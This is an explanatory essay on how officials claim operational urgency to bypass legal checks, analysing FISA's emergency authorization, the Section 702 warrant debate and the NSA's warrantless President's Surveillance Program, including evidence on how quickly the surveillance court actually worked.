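# Claims of operational urgency as a pretext for escaping legal oversight

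## What does it mean to call a legal check too slow?

Many laws require prior authorization, which means that an official may not act until someone else has approved. A detective who wants to search a house must usually persuade a judge to sign a warrant, and an American intelligence agency that wants to tap a telephone inside the United States must usually get approval from a special court. This requirement keeps the person who wants the search from also deciding whether it is justified. The US Supreme Court held in *Johnson v. United States* (1948) that this decision belongs, as a rule, to a judicial officer and not to the police.

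Officials who skip a legal check often say it would have taken too long. They said this about the President's Surveillance Program, under which the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting calls and emails in October 2001 without orders from the court Congress had created to issue them. Urgency came up again in 2026 in a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use of Anthropic's models.

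The argument that a legal check is too slow is old, and sometimes it is right. In *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke (1689) defended a ruler's power to act without the law, and occasionally against it, partly because a lawmaking assembly is "too numerous, and so too slow" for executive work. He gave the example of a fire. When the house next door is burning, someone may have to pull down an innocent man's house to stop the flames, without waiting for a parliament to approve it. But people also call a check "too slow" when their complaint has little to do with time.

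### Approval time and the decision window

A legal check is too slow for an action only if the approval time exceeds the decision window. Approval time runs from when officials decide to seek approval to when they have an answer, including the hours the agency's own lawyers spend on the papers. The decision window is the time within which someone must act for the action to achieve its purpose. For example, a court that takes five days is too slow if a phone's owner will throw it away by morning, but fast enough if he will keep it for a month.

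American surveillance law already contains this comparison. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the country, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules on applications under it. Under the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order*, the Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department, may start surveillance without an order if an emergency arises "before an order authorizing such surveillance can with due diligence be obtained". The U.S. Congress (1978) put the same test in the original act, *Public Law 95-511*. The words "due diligence" matter because an agency that delays a request for four days and then claims an emergency has created the emergency itself.

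An emergency authorization lets an official lawfully act at once and seek the required approval shortly afterwards. The Attorney General must tell a judge at the time and file a full application within seven days. If the judge refuses, the surveillance must stop and the government may not use what it collected as evidence. It also may not use or disclose what it learned about Americans without their consent, unless the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury and the Attorney General approves.

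Whether a legal check is too slow depends on how long approval takes by the fastest lawful route. An official who cites the ordinary approval time when an emergency route was available has therefore used the wrong figure.

In practice, officials have to estimate both durations, often at night and with poor information, so the statute requires only that the Attorney General's determination be reasonable. The window ends when the action would no longer serve its purpose, but most leads lose their value gradually, so two honest people could disagree about when that is.

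### Four complaints about one telephone number

A current American dispute shows how easily different complaints are confused. In 2008 Congress added Section 702 to FISA, which let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The resulting database includes those foreigners' communications with Americans, and FBI agents can search it for an American's name or number. Reformers want a court to approve such searches first. They failed again in April 2026, when Congress passed a 45-day extension without that requirement, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). In June the House did not pass another short extension, leaving the authority close to lapsing, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026).

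Wray (2023), then the FBI's director, called a warrant rule "a de facto ban" in *Worldwide Threats to the Homeland*. He argued that some applications would not meet the legal standard, and that the others would meet it only after agents had spent scarce resources, filed a lengthy document and lost significant time. Of these complaints, only the lost time is about speed.

A hypothetical case shows how they differ. At 2 a.m., American soldiers abroad raid a bomb-maker's flat and capture a laptop with a US phone number in its address book. An analyst wants to listen to calls on that number, and expects its user to hear of the raid by 8 a.m. and get rid of the phone. The decision window is therefore six hours, but an ordinary application to the court takes five days.

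*The wait for an answer.* When the ordinary route takes five days and officials have six hours, that route is too slow. But if the agency's lawyers can put the facts before the Attorney General in two hours, the emergency route is fast enough, and the law as a whole is not too slow. If the user will be gone in thirty minutes, even the emergency route is too slow and the complaint is justified. The remedy is to shorten the wait, for instance by keeping a lawyer and a judge on call overnight, or to let officials act first and apply afterwards.

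An emergency clause can also be of little use if its grace period is too short. The 1978 act allowed emergency surveillance in the United States for only 24 hours without a court order, and the limit is now seven days. Lawyers who need five days to prepare an application would meet the current deadline but would have missed the original one.

*The labour of preparing requests.* Suppose that the laptop holds 3,000 numbers and each application takes twenty hours of a lawyer's time. That makes 60,000 hours, or about a year's work for thirty lawyers, even if none of the numbers is urgent. In *Review and Reform*, Klein (2026), a former official now at the University of Texas, described an individual FISA order as the end of "a laborious process". He has a point, since Section 702 covers nearly 350,000 foreign targets a year, according to KIOS. Congress dealt with this workload by having the surveillance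 court approve the rules for collection once a year instead of approving each target. More staff or shorter forms would also help, but a faster judge would not help much, because most of the delay comes from preparing the applications.

Labour can cause delay when requests pile up, and how serious the delay is depends on the number of requests, which can change a great deal. Klein himself reported that FBI searches for Americans in the Section 702 data fell from nearly 4 million in 2021 to 5,518 in 2024, or about fifteen a day. (The true figure for 2024 may be higher, since the FBI failed to track one of its search methods.) Labour that would be overwhelming at the first figure looks manageable at the second. In *Johnson v. United States*, which concerned a single search, the officers' only excuses were inconvenience and "some slight delay" in preparing papers, and the Supreme Court found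 such reasons "never very convincing".

A legal check may be called too slow when the request could not meet its standard at any speed. To listen to calls, the government needs probable cause to believe that its target is a foreign power or the agent of one, and that such a power or agent is using the telephone or is about to. Suppose an analyst has only a number from a bomb-maker's address book. It could belong to an accomplice, a cousin, or a garage that once repaired the bomb-maker's car. Even a judge who was immediately available would probably refuse the request. The emergency route would not solve this problem, because it still requires the Attorney General to reasonably determine that the factual basis for an order exists.

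Klein concedes that agents early in an investigation "likely lack probable cause", and he treats this as a reason against a warrant rule, because agents search the database to find connections they do not yet know about. That may be a good argument for a lower standard, which is for the legislature to set, but it is not an argument about speed. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel who also opposes a warrant rule, suggested what a different standard could look like. In *Answers to Written Questions from Members of the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Baker (2026) asked what would follow if Congress insists on probable cause: "Probable cause to believe what?" The answer might be that a search will produce information relevant to a particular national security investigation, which is easier to show than that someone is a foreign agent.

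He also proposed a "staircase" of searches, with stricter conditions at each step. The analyst could first check whether the number appears in existing data, then look at who called whom, and only then look at content. For new call records, the U.S. Code's *Authorization during emergencies* provides a separate emergency route with the same "due diligence" test.

The complaint about the standard is also a complaint about time in one case, when only the search would reveal the emergency. Baker is right that a search takes seconds and that "delay can be fatal", and the emergency exception he wants in any warrant rule would cover only dangers that agents already know of. But the public examples do little to show how often such emergencies arise. In the best one, which Klein recounts, a search linked someone in the United States to a foreign terrorist group, and the FBI stopped an attack within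 weeks. The search was plainly useful, but Klein does not say whether the FBI could still have stopped the attack if the search had been delayed by three days.

*Unwillingness to let an outsider know or refuse.* Suppose there is only one phone number, the facts are strong and the Attorney General is available, but the analyst's superior still does not call because a judge might ask what else the agency is collecting or might refuse. Fear of a leak can be a legitimate reason to limit who knows, but secret proceedings can address it, and FISA judges already hear from the government alone. No procedure for prior authorization can remove the possibility of refusal, because a check that cannot end in refusal does not authorize anything.

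This last complaint is hard to detect from outside because nobody states it. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, described a possible example. From 2018 the FBI needed a court order before reading the results of certain searches in criminal investigations unrelated to national security. Goitein (2026) wrote in *Review and Reform* that this situation arose at least 100 times in six years and that the FBI never obtained an order. If a slow court had been the obstacle, one would expect at least a few late orders. She also identified an innocent cause of some, but not all, of the violations. FBI software displayed 100 characters of text around each search term, so some agents had protected content on the screen before they had decided to read it. The absence of any orders is stronger evidence against a merely slow court than it is for evasion,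 since an agency that neglected the rule would leave much the same record.

### When urgency is a pretext

A pretext is a stated reason other than the one the official acted on, and it may still be true. Even if six hours was too short for the court, urgency is a pretext if the analyst's superior had decided months earlier never to go to a judge. An investigator therefore has to establish whether approval time exceeded the decision window and whether the official bypassed the check for that reason. Measured times can settle the first question, but the second requires evidence of what people knew, said and did at the time, and courts have their own tests for it.

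A false claim of urgency may be an honest error. The official may not have known about the emergency route, or may have believed that an order took five days when it took one. Locke similarly distinguished rulers who used their discretion for "private ends" from good rulers, whom the people forgave when they erred through "human frailty or mistake".

This distinction is harder to draw in a real case. In 2020, Goitein reports, FBI agents ran 141 searches for people who had protested against the police killing of George Floyd, although nothing connected them to the foreign intelligence in the database. Baker granted that the nature of some searches of activists suggested an improper motive, but he concluded that they were good-faith errors, made from a "just in case" habit, because no further evidence of malice had come out. The strength of that inference depends on how thoroughly anyone looked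 for such evidence. Whatever the agent's motive, a search run just in case has hardly any decision window that a legal check could cause the agent to miss.

The analyst's superior may also have mixed motives, being both in a hurry and glad to avoid the judge. One test is whether he would have applied to the court if he had had a week to spare. If so, he bypassed it because of the urgency, not because he dislikes judges. If he would have bypassed it anyway, the hurry made no difference to the outcome, however sincerely he felt it. Where both reasons moved him, "there was no time" is an incomplete explanation rather than strictly a pretext, but it still hides something an overseer would want to know.

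Urgency can also be real at first and then lapse. Suppose the analyst starts listening at 4 a.m. with good reason and is still listening a month later, without having applied to anyone for approval. If an application takes five days, there was ample time for one by the second week, and using the first night's explanation to justify the new surveillance would be either an error or a pretext. FISA sets deadlines to guard against this. Under the U.S. Code, emergency surveillance without an order ends when officials have the information they wanted, when the judge refuses the application or after seven days, whichever comes first. A related power, for foreign targets who turn up inside the country, lasts at most 72 hours and ends earlier if officials no longer reasonably believe that anyone's life or safety is in danger. By contrast, the President's Surveillance Program began within weeks of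 the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the last of its parts came under court orders only in January 2007.

### One urgent act and a standing exemption

A standing exemption releases a whole class of actions from a check, whether or not each action is urgent. In Locke's example, a fire justifies pulling down the house next door to stop it spreading. An argument for giving the fire brigade a permanent licence to pull down houses would need grounds beyond that one emergency.

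Suppose that ten of the laptop's 3,000 numbers belong to people who will disappear by morning. Emergency authorization exists for cases like those ten. An exemption for every number on every captured laptop also removes review for the other 2,990, for which approval time never exceeded the decision window. To defend the exemption on grounds of speed, someone has to show either that nearly all the actions it covers are urgent or that nobody can identify the urgent ones in time.

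The second of these is the strongest form of Klein's argument about early searches. It can be true, but the available figures are a reason for caution. According to Baker, 98% of searches turn up nothing derogatory. A few of those may still have been urgent, such as searches made to warn the victim of a hacking attack, but it is hard to believe that most were. Congress has also distinguished searches by urgency in a related rule. In 2024 it banned searches of Section 702 data made solely to find evidence of crime, with an exception for those that could help avert a threat to life or serious injury.

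Later review can also limit how long a mistake lasts. If the Attorney General wrongly approves a wiretap, a judge sees the application within a week and can stop it. Under an exemption with no later review, the same mistake can recur for years before anyone outside the agency learns of it.

Officials also have a long decision window for creating the exemption itself. Locke allowed the ruler to act where the law was silent only until the legislature "can conveniently be assembled". Officials who plan to run a program for years have time to ask the legislature. They may still prefer to keep the program secret, but then they should have to defend secrecy as their reason.

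Some standing exemptions may still be legitimate. Section 702 is an exemption from individual orders, and its defenders justify it by the number of targets and because those targets are foreigners abroad, who in Klein's view have no claim to the protection of an individual order. Congress enacted it by public statute with an expiry date, and gave the court a yearly review of the rules. An exemption that officials grant themselves has none of those safeguards, and it tends to outlast the people who first had a reason for it. Locke thought the reigns of good princes were the most dangerous to liberty because their successors would cite what they had done as precedent and claim it as a right.

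## How did officials justify bypassing the surveillance court?

Through the President's Surveillance Program, the executive branch gave itself a standing exemption from the surveillance court's process. Officials defended the program mainly by citing the need for speed. They said the court's procedure suited long investigations of known agents but could not keep up with terrorists whom nobody had yet identified.

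### The ordinary route and the emergency route

An agency that wanted a FISA order in 2001 worked with the Office of Intelligence Policy and Review, a Justice Department unit that presented applications to the surveillance court. According to the *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2009), an application had to identify or describe the target, give facts showing probable cause that the target was a foreign power (which includes a group engaged in international terrorism) or its agent, and explain how the government would limit what it kept and shared about Americans.

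A senior national security official then had to certify that the information sought was foreign intelligence and that normal investigative techniques could not reasonably obtain it. The Attorney General or his deputy had to approve and sign the application, which then went to a judge for approval. An order against an American target lasted 90 days, and the government could renew it on the same grounds. Justice Department and FBI officials told the inspector general that the process took a great deal of time and labor.

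An emergency authorization allowed surveillance to begin before a judge ruled on it. By the time officials defended the program in public, the government had 72 hours to apply to the court afterwards, up from the original 24. But the Attorney General first had to determine that the facts would support an ordinary order, so someone still had to show him the evidence before the surveillance began.

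### How the program began

The fullest account of the program's origin comes from the Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2009), whom Congress ordered to investigate it jointly. In the days after September 11, 2001, Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, expanded its surveillance under powers he already had. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, told Vice President Cheney about this, and Cheney asked whether the NSA could do more. Hayden replied through Tenet that it could do nothing more within its existing authority. Tenet then telephoned Hayden to ask what the NSA could do with additional authority.

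Hayden took the question to his staff, who were already working on what they called the "international gap", meaning communications with one end in the United States and the other abroad. The NSA needed a court order to collect these communications from a wire inside the country, both for their content and for the records of who had contacted whom.

Hayden judged that FISA could not close this gap. Getting an order was slow because it took extensive coordination and separate legal and policy reviews by several agencies. The emergency route did not let the NSA start immediately either, because the Attorney General first had to make sure that the surveillance would meet FISA's standards and be acceptable to the court. Hayden told the White House that collecting these communications without court orders would make the NSA faster and more agile.

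The House intelligence committee had asked the NSA for technical help in drafting an amendment to FISA that would let the President order surveillance for foreign intelligence without going to court. On September 20, the NSA's General Counsel wrote to Alberto Gonzales, the White House Counsel, to ask whether the proposal had merit. The inspectors general found no record of a reply and could not determine why nobody pursued the amendment at that time.

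After two more meetings with Hayden, Cheney told him to work out a solution with David Addington, the Vice President's lawyer. According to Hayden, Addington wrote the first authorization. Hayden supplied the technical knowledge, and nobody else from the NSA, including its General Counsel, took part in the drafting. Hayden also recalled no Justice Department officials in these discussions, although Gonzales told the department's inspector general that he would be "shocked" if it had not been represented at the White House meeting. Attorney General John Ashcroft approved the document "as to form and legality" on October 4, 2001. According to NSA records, he first learned of the program that day. Daniel Levin, who advised Ashcroft on national security, recalled Ashcroft saying that someone had pushed the paper in front of him and told him to sign it. Bush signed it the same day, 23 days after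 the attacks.

This history depends heavily on Hayden's memory. Tenet, Ashcroft and Addington declined to speak to the investigators or did not respond, and the inspectors' reports contain no comparable first-hand account from the Vice President's side.

The authorization allowed more than Hayden had asked for. It let the NSA intercept the content of any communication if there was probable cause to believe that one party was engaged in international terrorism, even if both parties were inside the United States. No judge would decide whether that standard was met. Hayden said that he noticed the domestic part only when Addington raised it in a meeting about renewal, and that he refused to use it. He told Addington that the NSA was a foreign intelligence agency and that its equipment did not support domestic collection. He also said that before intercepting a domestic call, he would want evidence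 so strong that the case might as well go to the surveillance court. Addington removed the power from the next authorization.

The NSA could also collect metadata, information about a communication other than its content. For a telephone call, this was the two numbers and the date, time and duration. For an email, it included the addresses but not the subject line or text. The authorization covered metadata whenever one end of the communication was abroad or no party was known to be a US citizen. The NSA collected these records in bulk, in quantities the Justice Department's inspector general described as vast.

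### Renewing the emergency

Each authorization expired after a few weeks unless President Bush renewed it. He signed 43 between October 4, 2001, and December 8, 2006, or one every 45 days on average. Each included a finding that an extraordinary emergency still existed and that the circumstances created an urgent and compelling government interest in surveillance without court orders. Steven Bradbury, a later acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, said the terms were short mainly to make officials review the program often.

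A memorandum on the terrorist threat accompanied each renewal. The CIA prepared these at first. John Moseman, chief of staff to Director of Central Intelligence Tenet, told the agency's analysts to write an objective appraisal, and initially they did not know how it would be used. Moseman then added a closing paragraph, which he recalled first receiving from either Gonzales or Addington. It said that terrorist groups had the ability and intention to attack again inside the United States, and it recommended that the President authorize the surveillance. Tenet signed the memorandum and sent it to the White House, which had written the recommendation itself, at least at first.

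John Rizzo, a CIA lawyer who reviewed drafts of the memoranda, sometimes asked for more information or revisions because he thought a draft contained too little threat information or did not make a compelling case for renewal. No director ever withheld his signature. By 2005, when the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence was responsible for the memoranda, people who worked on them called them the "scary memos", according to the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) by the Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI. They understood that a memorandum identifying a threat would probably lead to a renewal.

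Analysts told the investigators that they had overwhelming intelligence about the danger from al-Qaeda, most of it from sources other than the program. The inspector general for the new office also found its way of preparing the memoranda reasonable. But the memoranda concerned how dangerous the terrorists were, and a serious threat did not make every lead urgent. Justice Department lawyers used the memoranda to decide whether the danger was still great enough to make searches without warrants reasonable under the Fourth Amendment.

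The routine broke down once, in March 2004, when Deputy Attorney General James Comey, standing in for the hospitalized Ashcroft, refused to certify a renewal. Jack Goldsmith, by then head of the Office of Legal Counsel, had questioned whether the legal arguments supported parts of the program. Gonzales certified the renewal himself, and several senior officials considered resigning before the White House agreed to changes.

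Officials also cited urgency to explain skipping a check within the Justice Department. The Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch on what the law allows, and its lawyers traditionally review one another's opinions rigorously. On November 2, 2001, four weeks after the program began, John Yoo, a deputy in the office, wrote its first opinion directly supporting the program. He noted at the start that the opinion had not gone through the usual editing and review because of the subject's high sensitivity and "the time pressures involved". Yoo was the only person in the office with access to the program. Jay Bybee, who became head of the office that month, never learned of the work while he was there.

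In October 2002, when the program was a year old, Yoo wrote another opinion with the same basic analysis. It again lacked the usual review, and Yoo included almost the same caveat, but he now cited the subject's "level of classification" instead of time pressure. Gonzales told the Justice Department's inspector general that Bush personally decided which Justice Department officials could know about the program, and that Ashcroft had complained it was "inconvenient" not to have his deputy and his chief of staff among them.

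### The public defense

The New York Times revealed the interception of calls and emails in December 2005, and Bush confirmed it in a radio address on December 17. Two days later, Gonzales and Hayden (2005) defended the program in *Press Briefing by Attorney General Alberto Gonzales and General Michael Hayden*. By then Gonzales was Attorney General and Hayden was deputy to the Director of National Intelligence. Gonzales said NSA staff had told him that FISA did not give them the speed and agility they needed "in all circumstances" against this enemy. He also said the government still used the court and valued it.

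Hayden argued that FISA was built for long coverage of people whom the government already knew to be foreign agents. The program was meant to detect attackers and stop them. It covered a number for a much shorter time than a court order typically would, and the NSA dropped the number quickly if the reasoning that had led to it proved wrong.

In the speech *Remarks by General Michael V. Hayden*, Hayden (2006) imagined the NSA intercepting a call in July 2001 between Khalid Shaikh Mohammed, al-Qaeda's operations chief, in Karachi and Mohamed Atta, one of the September 11 hijackers, in Laurel, Maryland. He was objecting to the phrase "domestic spying", but the example also helps to show why speed might matter. If an analyst first learns of the Maryland number when the call begins, the NSA may have only the length of the call to decide whether to listen. An order that arrives the next morning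 would let the NSA hear later calls on that number, if there are any.

Reporters kept asking about emergency surveillance, which they understood to mean that the NSA could start listening and get permission within 72 hours. Hayden told them this was wrong, because only the Attorney General could authorize it, and he needed enough evidence to believe that he could justify it to the court. At the December briefing, Hayden had said that even an emergency authorization meant assembling arguments and passing paperwork around. Under the program, NSA staff made the decision themselves, with a shift supervisor's approval and a record of the reasons. On this account, the delay that mattered came before the Attorney General's approval, so giving the government more days to apply to the court afterwards would not have shortened it.

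Officials argued that getting a warrant took too long. In testimony prepared for a Senate hearing on February 6, 2006, Gonzales planned to call the warrant process lengthy and to warn that "even a very short delay" could decide whether the government stopped the next attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Official Defends Domestic Wiretap Program*. On February 5, Hayden told television audiences that the law ruled out "hot pursuit" of terrorist communications, even in an emergency. Bush also used the phrase "hot pursuit" the following month, in remarks that Daily Kos, a political blog, reproduced. He called FISA "slow and cumbersome" for the work Hayden wanted to do.

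Hayden also responded to the suspicion that the NSA wanted to avoid judges. He said the agency was using the court at record rates and would have used it here too if it had worked as well. He added that three experienced NSA lawyers had separately told him the program was lawful, and that the agency's General Counsel and inspector general reviewed it closely. He did not base his case on the labor of preparing applications. He denied that the agency had bypassed the court "to save typing," and when a reporter asked whether the volume of surveillance had made FISA unworkable, he said it had not.

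Hayden claimed that the program had produced information the government could not otherwise have obtained, partly because of its speed. He also believed that it would have detected some of the September 11 hijackers if it had existed earlier. He gave no examples because he said details would help the enemy, so his audience could not check either claim.

Hayden said the program had a "quicker trigger" than FISA and "a subtly softer trigger". The NSA could get approval faster and act on weaker grounds. In public, officials described the standard as a reasonable basis to believe that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or worked with it. An analyst could therefore prefer the program because a judge would take too long, because a judge would refuse, or for both reasons.

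One reporter suggested that, as a compromise, the NSA could afterwards send a judge the reasons that shift supervisors already recorded. Hayden replied that this was a question of "efficiencies", and that in the NSA's operational judgment the program protected the country better than FISA could. He said he could not explain much further without revealing how the NSA worked.

Reporters also asked why the administration had not sought a new law. Gonzales said that certain members of Congress had advised officials that they were unlikely to get one, at least without exposing the program and so destroying it. According to Time, he later complained that critics had "misinterpreted or misconstrued" this statement. Hayden also defended the decision not to seek a law, citing the risk that a public debate would reveal the NSA's methods.

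The public defense covered only part of the program. Officials had confirmed that the NSA intercepted international calls and emails involving suspected members or associates of al-Qaeda, but had not acknowledged that it also collected metadata in bulk, including records of who contacted whom. Hayden assured his audience that the program was not a "driftnet" that scooped up conversations and sorted them afterwards. That assurance addressed only the content of communications. His argument that the NSA had to decide quickly about a single suspicious call did not explain why it needed records in bulk.

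### The claim of presidential power

The court's slowness could explain why officials wanted to bypass it, but they also needed a legal argument, because FISA prohibited this kind of surveillance unless a statute authorized it. Gonzales said Congress had passed that statute in September 2001, when it authorized the President to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible for the attacks. The resolution did not mention surveillance. Gonzales pointed out that it did not mention detention either, and that Justice O'Connor's plurality opinion in *Hamdi* (2004) had still found that it allowed the military to detain an American captured on the battlefield. She had reasoned that detention was a fundamental part of waging war, and Gonzales thought this was even more true of intercepting the enemy's messages.

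He also claimed that the Constitution gave the President, as commander in chief, the power to order the surveillance regardless of what Congress had authorized. Yoo had made a version of this argument in November 2001. He conceded that FISA "purports to be the exclusive statutory means" for such surveillance, but argued that reading it that way would unconstitutionally limit the President. He treated FISA as a "safe harbor", a procedure that the President could use but did not have to. He argued that the surveillance's legality depended on whether it was reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, and that no government interest outweighed national security.

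Yoo's successors found serious gaps in this reasoning. He had not discussed the part of FISA that allows surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war. That limit makes it hard to argue that Congress meant FISA to apply only in peacetime. Yoo also left out *Youngstown*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to keep up production during the Korean War. Justice Jackson wrote there that a President's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. In January 2009 Bradbury formally disowned Yoo's claim that FISA contained no clear restriction on the President in national security matters.

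Gonzales's argument from the force resolution also met resistance, including from the President's own party. Arlen Specter, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, called it "very strained and unrealistic". He wanted to know why the administration had not at least shown the program to the surveillance court's judges, who had an excellent record of keeping secrets. (Justice Department investigators later established that officials had told the court about the program in January 2002, but the public did not know this when Specter asked.)

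Neither legal argument depended on how long the court took. If the President has this power in wartime, he may bypass the court no matter how quickly it would rule. Gonzales told reporters that the government was "not legally required" to go to the court in these cases. Hayden said he had two lawful options and had chosen the more effective one.

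## Was the surveillance court too slow?

Whether the court was too slow was a factual question, separate from the legal question of whether the President had the power to bypass it. Government inspectors later gathered much of the evidence on the court's speed, but many of the numbers in their reports are redacted.

### The wait for an order

The most specific figures come from a leaked working draft by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009), written during its review of the program. An ordinary FISA order took four to six weeks on average, and an emergency authorization took a day to a day and a half. The corresponding passage of the declassified final review describes the process as slow but gives no averages, so these figures are best treated as rough.

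The averages cover the time from when the NSA sent a request to the Office of Intelligence Policy and Review until intercepted data reached the NSA. This isn't exactly the approval time, because it excludes the NSA's own preparation and includes any time a telephone company needed to make the connection after approval. The averages also don't separate the time taken by the judge from the time taken by the lawyers.

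Even so, the ordinary wait of at least four weeks for an order supports part of the complaint. NSA officials believed that terrorists could change their telephone numbers or internet addresses before approval came through. A suspect who changed phones every two weeks would have dropped his current phone before the order arrived.

The emergency route would still give the NSA more than twelve days of listening to that phone. It would be too slow, on average, for the six-hour window in the captured-laptop example, and too slow for a single call from an unknown number, the kind of case Hayden stressed. So the claim that even emergency authorization took too long is right for only some of the program's leads, and the inspectors' published findings do not show how many.

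Emergency surveillance could begin before a judge ruled, so the delay in those cases came from the executive branch. The NSA Office of the Inspector General reported that NSA intelligence officers, NSA lawyers and Justice Department lawyers each had to be satisfied with a request before it moved on. A senior Defense Department official, usually the Secretary or his deputy, then certified the request before it went to the Attorney General.

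The law required the Attorney General to decide personally, but its emergency clause did not require all those separate reviews. The draft also describes him as having to be certain that the court would grant a warrant, whereas the statute required a reasonable determination. Some caution made sense, given the consequences of a refusal. But a president who could set up a secret program in three weeks could also have had the reviewers work together overnight.

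In 2007, the Justice Department itself blamed the delay on the need for emergency authorization from the Attorney General. It told Judge Roger Vinson of the surveillance court that intelligence might be lost in the time this took, according to the Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI.

The program had delays of its own. The final NSA review, which appears in the same volume as the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Report on Review of the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), describes how the NSA handled selectors, the telephone numbers and internet addresses whose communications it collected. Analysts could add a foreign selector on their own authority, but a selector inside the United States needed extra paperwork and a senior manager's approval.

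In an audit that began in November 2004, the NSA's inspector general compared the domestic selectors that managers had approved with those actually under collection. Staff had been too slow to start collection on some approved selectors, and had not started on others until the auditors noticed. They handled requests by email, and nobody monitored the process. Redactions hide how many selectors this affected, and the agency fixed the problem once it knew. Still, one would expect an agency that had bypassed the court to save hours to monitor how quickly its own staff acted on approvals.

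### What the officials who ran the process said

The government used emergency authorizations far more often after September 11. Daily Kos counted 113 in the following year and 170 by April 2003, compared with 46 in the previous 23 years. The rate rose from two a year to about two a week. Daily Kos is a partisan blog and a weak source for such counts, but its figures are consistent with what the official in charge told Congress.

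That official was James Baker, who ran the Office of Intelligence Policy and Review (not Stewart Baker, the former NSA lawyer quoted earlier). In July 2002, James Baker told the Senate intelligence committee that recent changes to the law had made the government "quicker, more flexible, and more focused" in watching suspected terrorists in the United States (Baker, 2002, *Proposals to Amend the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978*). He singled out the longer deadline for applying to the court after an emergency authorization, which he said had let his office make full use of the emergency route so that the government could act swiftly.

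Baker was thanking the legislators who had given his department these powers, so he was unlikely to complain. He also could not discuss the secret program in an open hearing. But the NSA had briefed him on it that January, and he was better placed than almost anyone to judge how fast the ordinary system could work.

Baker took a similar view in 2007, after leaving the job, when he told the House intelligence committee that the FISA process had "worked during wartime", according to Talking Points Memo's *Ex-Justice Department Official Contradicts Intel Chief*. *Testimony of James A. Baker* (Baker, 2007) dates his responsibilities from 1998 to January 2007, so his experience covered the whole life of the program. His judgment counts against the idea that the court could not function in an emergency, but it does not settle whether the court could have handled the very large number of foreign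 selectors that the NSA wanted to cover.

### How quickly the judges ruled

The government eventually moved the program's main activities under court orders, and the joint report gives dates for several of the applications.

| Application | Filed | Judge's answer | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk telephone records | May 23, 2006 | Approved May 24, 2006 | 1 |
| Foreign selectors | December 13, 2006 | Approved January 10, 2007 | 28 |
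| Domestic selectors, filed separately | January 9, 2007 | Approved January 10, 2007 | 1 |
| Renewal for foreign selectors | March 20, 2007 | Refused orally March 29, 2007 | 9 |

These times exclude the government's long preparation, and the judges already knew about the program. The one-day ruling on domestic selectors especially overstates the court's speed. The government had first asked for them in its December application, and Judge Malcolm Howard told it to file again in a more traditional form, with particular numbers and addresses for a judge to assess.

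Preparing the first application took far longer than the court took to rule on it. According to the NSA review in the Department of Defense Inspector General's volume, talks with Justice Department lawyers about court orders for content began on June 1, 2005. The government got those orders 588 days later, or after about nineteen months. Its first application had been before the court for 28 of those days, so a faster judge could have saved at most four weeks. The lawyers presumably did not work on the matter continuously, and they were trying to fit an unusual program into an old statute.

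The earliest transition was quicker. On March 19, 2004, after the Justice Department had objected to parts of the program, Bush withdrew the authority to collect internet metadata in bulk and gave the NSA a week to stop. The NSA complied on March 26, and officials immediately began trying to recreate the authority through the court, according to a passage of the NSA draft quoted in emptywheel's *The 2009 Draft NSA IG Report Makes No Mention of One Illegal* (2013). Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly signed the order on July 14. By then the program had been running for almost three years, but the government had prepared a new kind of application and won approval within four months of losing the authority.

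These dates are for requests to approve whole categories of collection, which the court took days or weeks to decide. They don't show how fast a judge could have ruled on one suspicious telephone number at midnight.

### Too much work for each target

The complaint about the work FISA warrants required has better support than the complaint about waiting for them, although Hayden did not rely on it publicly. NSA officials feared that the many terrorist targets, who often changed how they communicated, would overwhelm the FISA process. The agency's associate general counsel for operations told investigators that the President could not get the number of warrants he needed to look for terrorists whose location nobody knew.

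Technology had added to the workload. Congress wrote FISA in 1978, when a foreigner abroad rarely used equipment in the United States to contact another foreigner. By 2001 a large share of the world's communications passed through the country, and many terrorists used American webmail services. The NSA needed a court order to collect their email from those services, even when the account holder was a foreigner outside the United States. Its lawyers therefore had to write applications for surveillance of people whom, in the agency's view, Congress had never meant FISA to protect.

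The court could handle some growth. Applications for surveillance and searches rose by almost three quarters, from 1,012 in 2000 to 1,758 in 2004, according to the Department of Justice. But that increase is little evidence of how the system would cope if each foreign email address needed its own application.

Events in 2007 are a better test of whether the court was too slow. In its December 2006 application, the government proposed that the court decide which groups the NSA could target and where. NSA officials would decide whether there was probable cause for each selector, and the court would review those decisions afterwards. Judge Howard accepted this approach for foreign selectors. Even so, the NSA and the Justice Department had to do a massive amount of work to carry out his order, submitting the selectors to him in batches over 90 days.

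When the order came up for renewal, a different judge, Vinson, was on duty. He concluded that FISA required the court itself to find probable cause, and that the government could not hand this decision to the NSA by writing it into the agency's "minimization procedures", the rules that limit what it keeps and shares about Americans. He read the statute as applying the same requirements to telephones used overseas as to those used at home.

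Vinson also addressed the government's argument that the NSA needed "speed and flexibility". He did not dispute that the usual procedure might cause the agency to miss intelligence, but he answered that Congress had weighed privacy against the need for intelligence when it wrote FISA, and that the court had to apply that balance until Congress changed it. He suggested that Congress consider doing so. He therefore ruled on who could change the procedure without deciding whether the government was right about the delay.

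In May 2007 Vinson approved a revised application that followed the more traditional approach. The extra work this required led the government to cover only a fraction of the foreign selectors it wanted, according to the Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI. The figures from before and after the change are redacted, but the Inspectors General describe a clear drop in the number covered.

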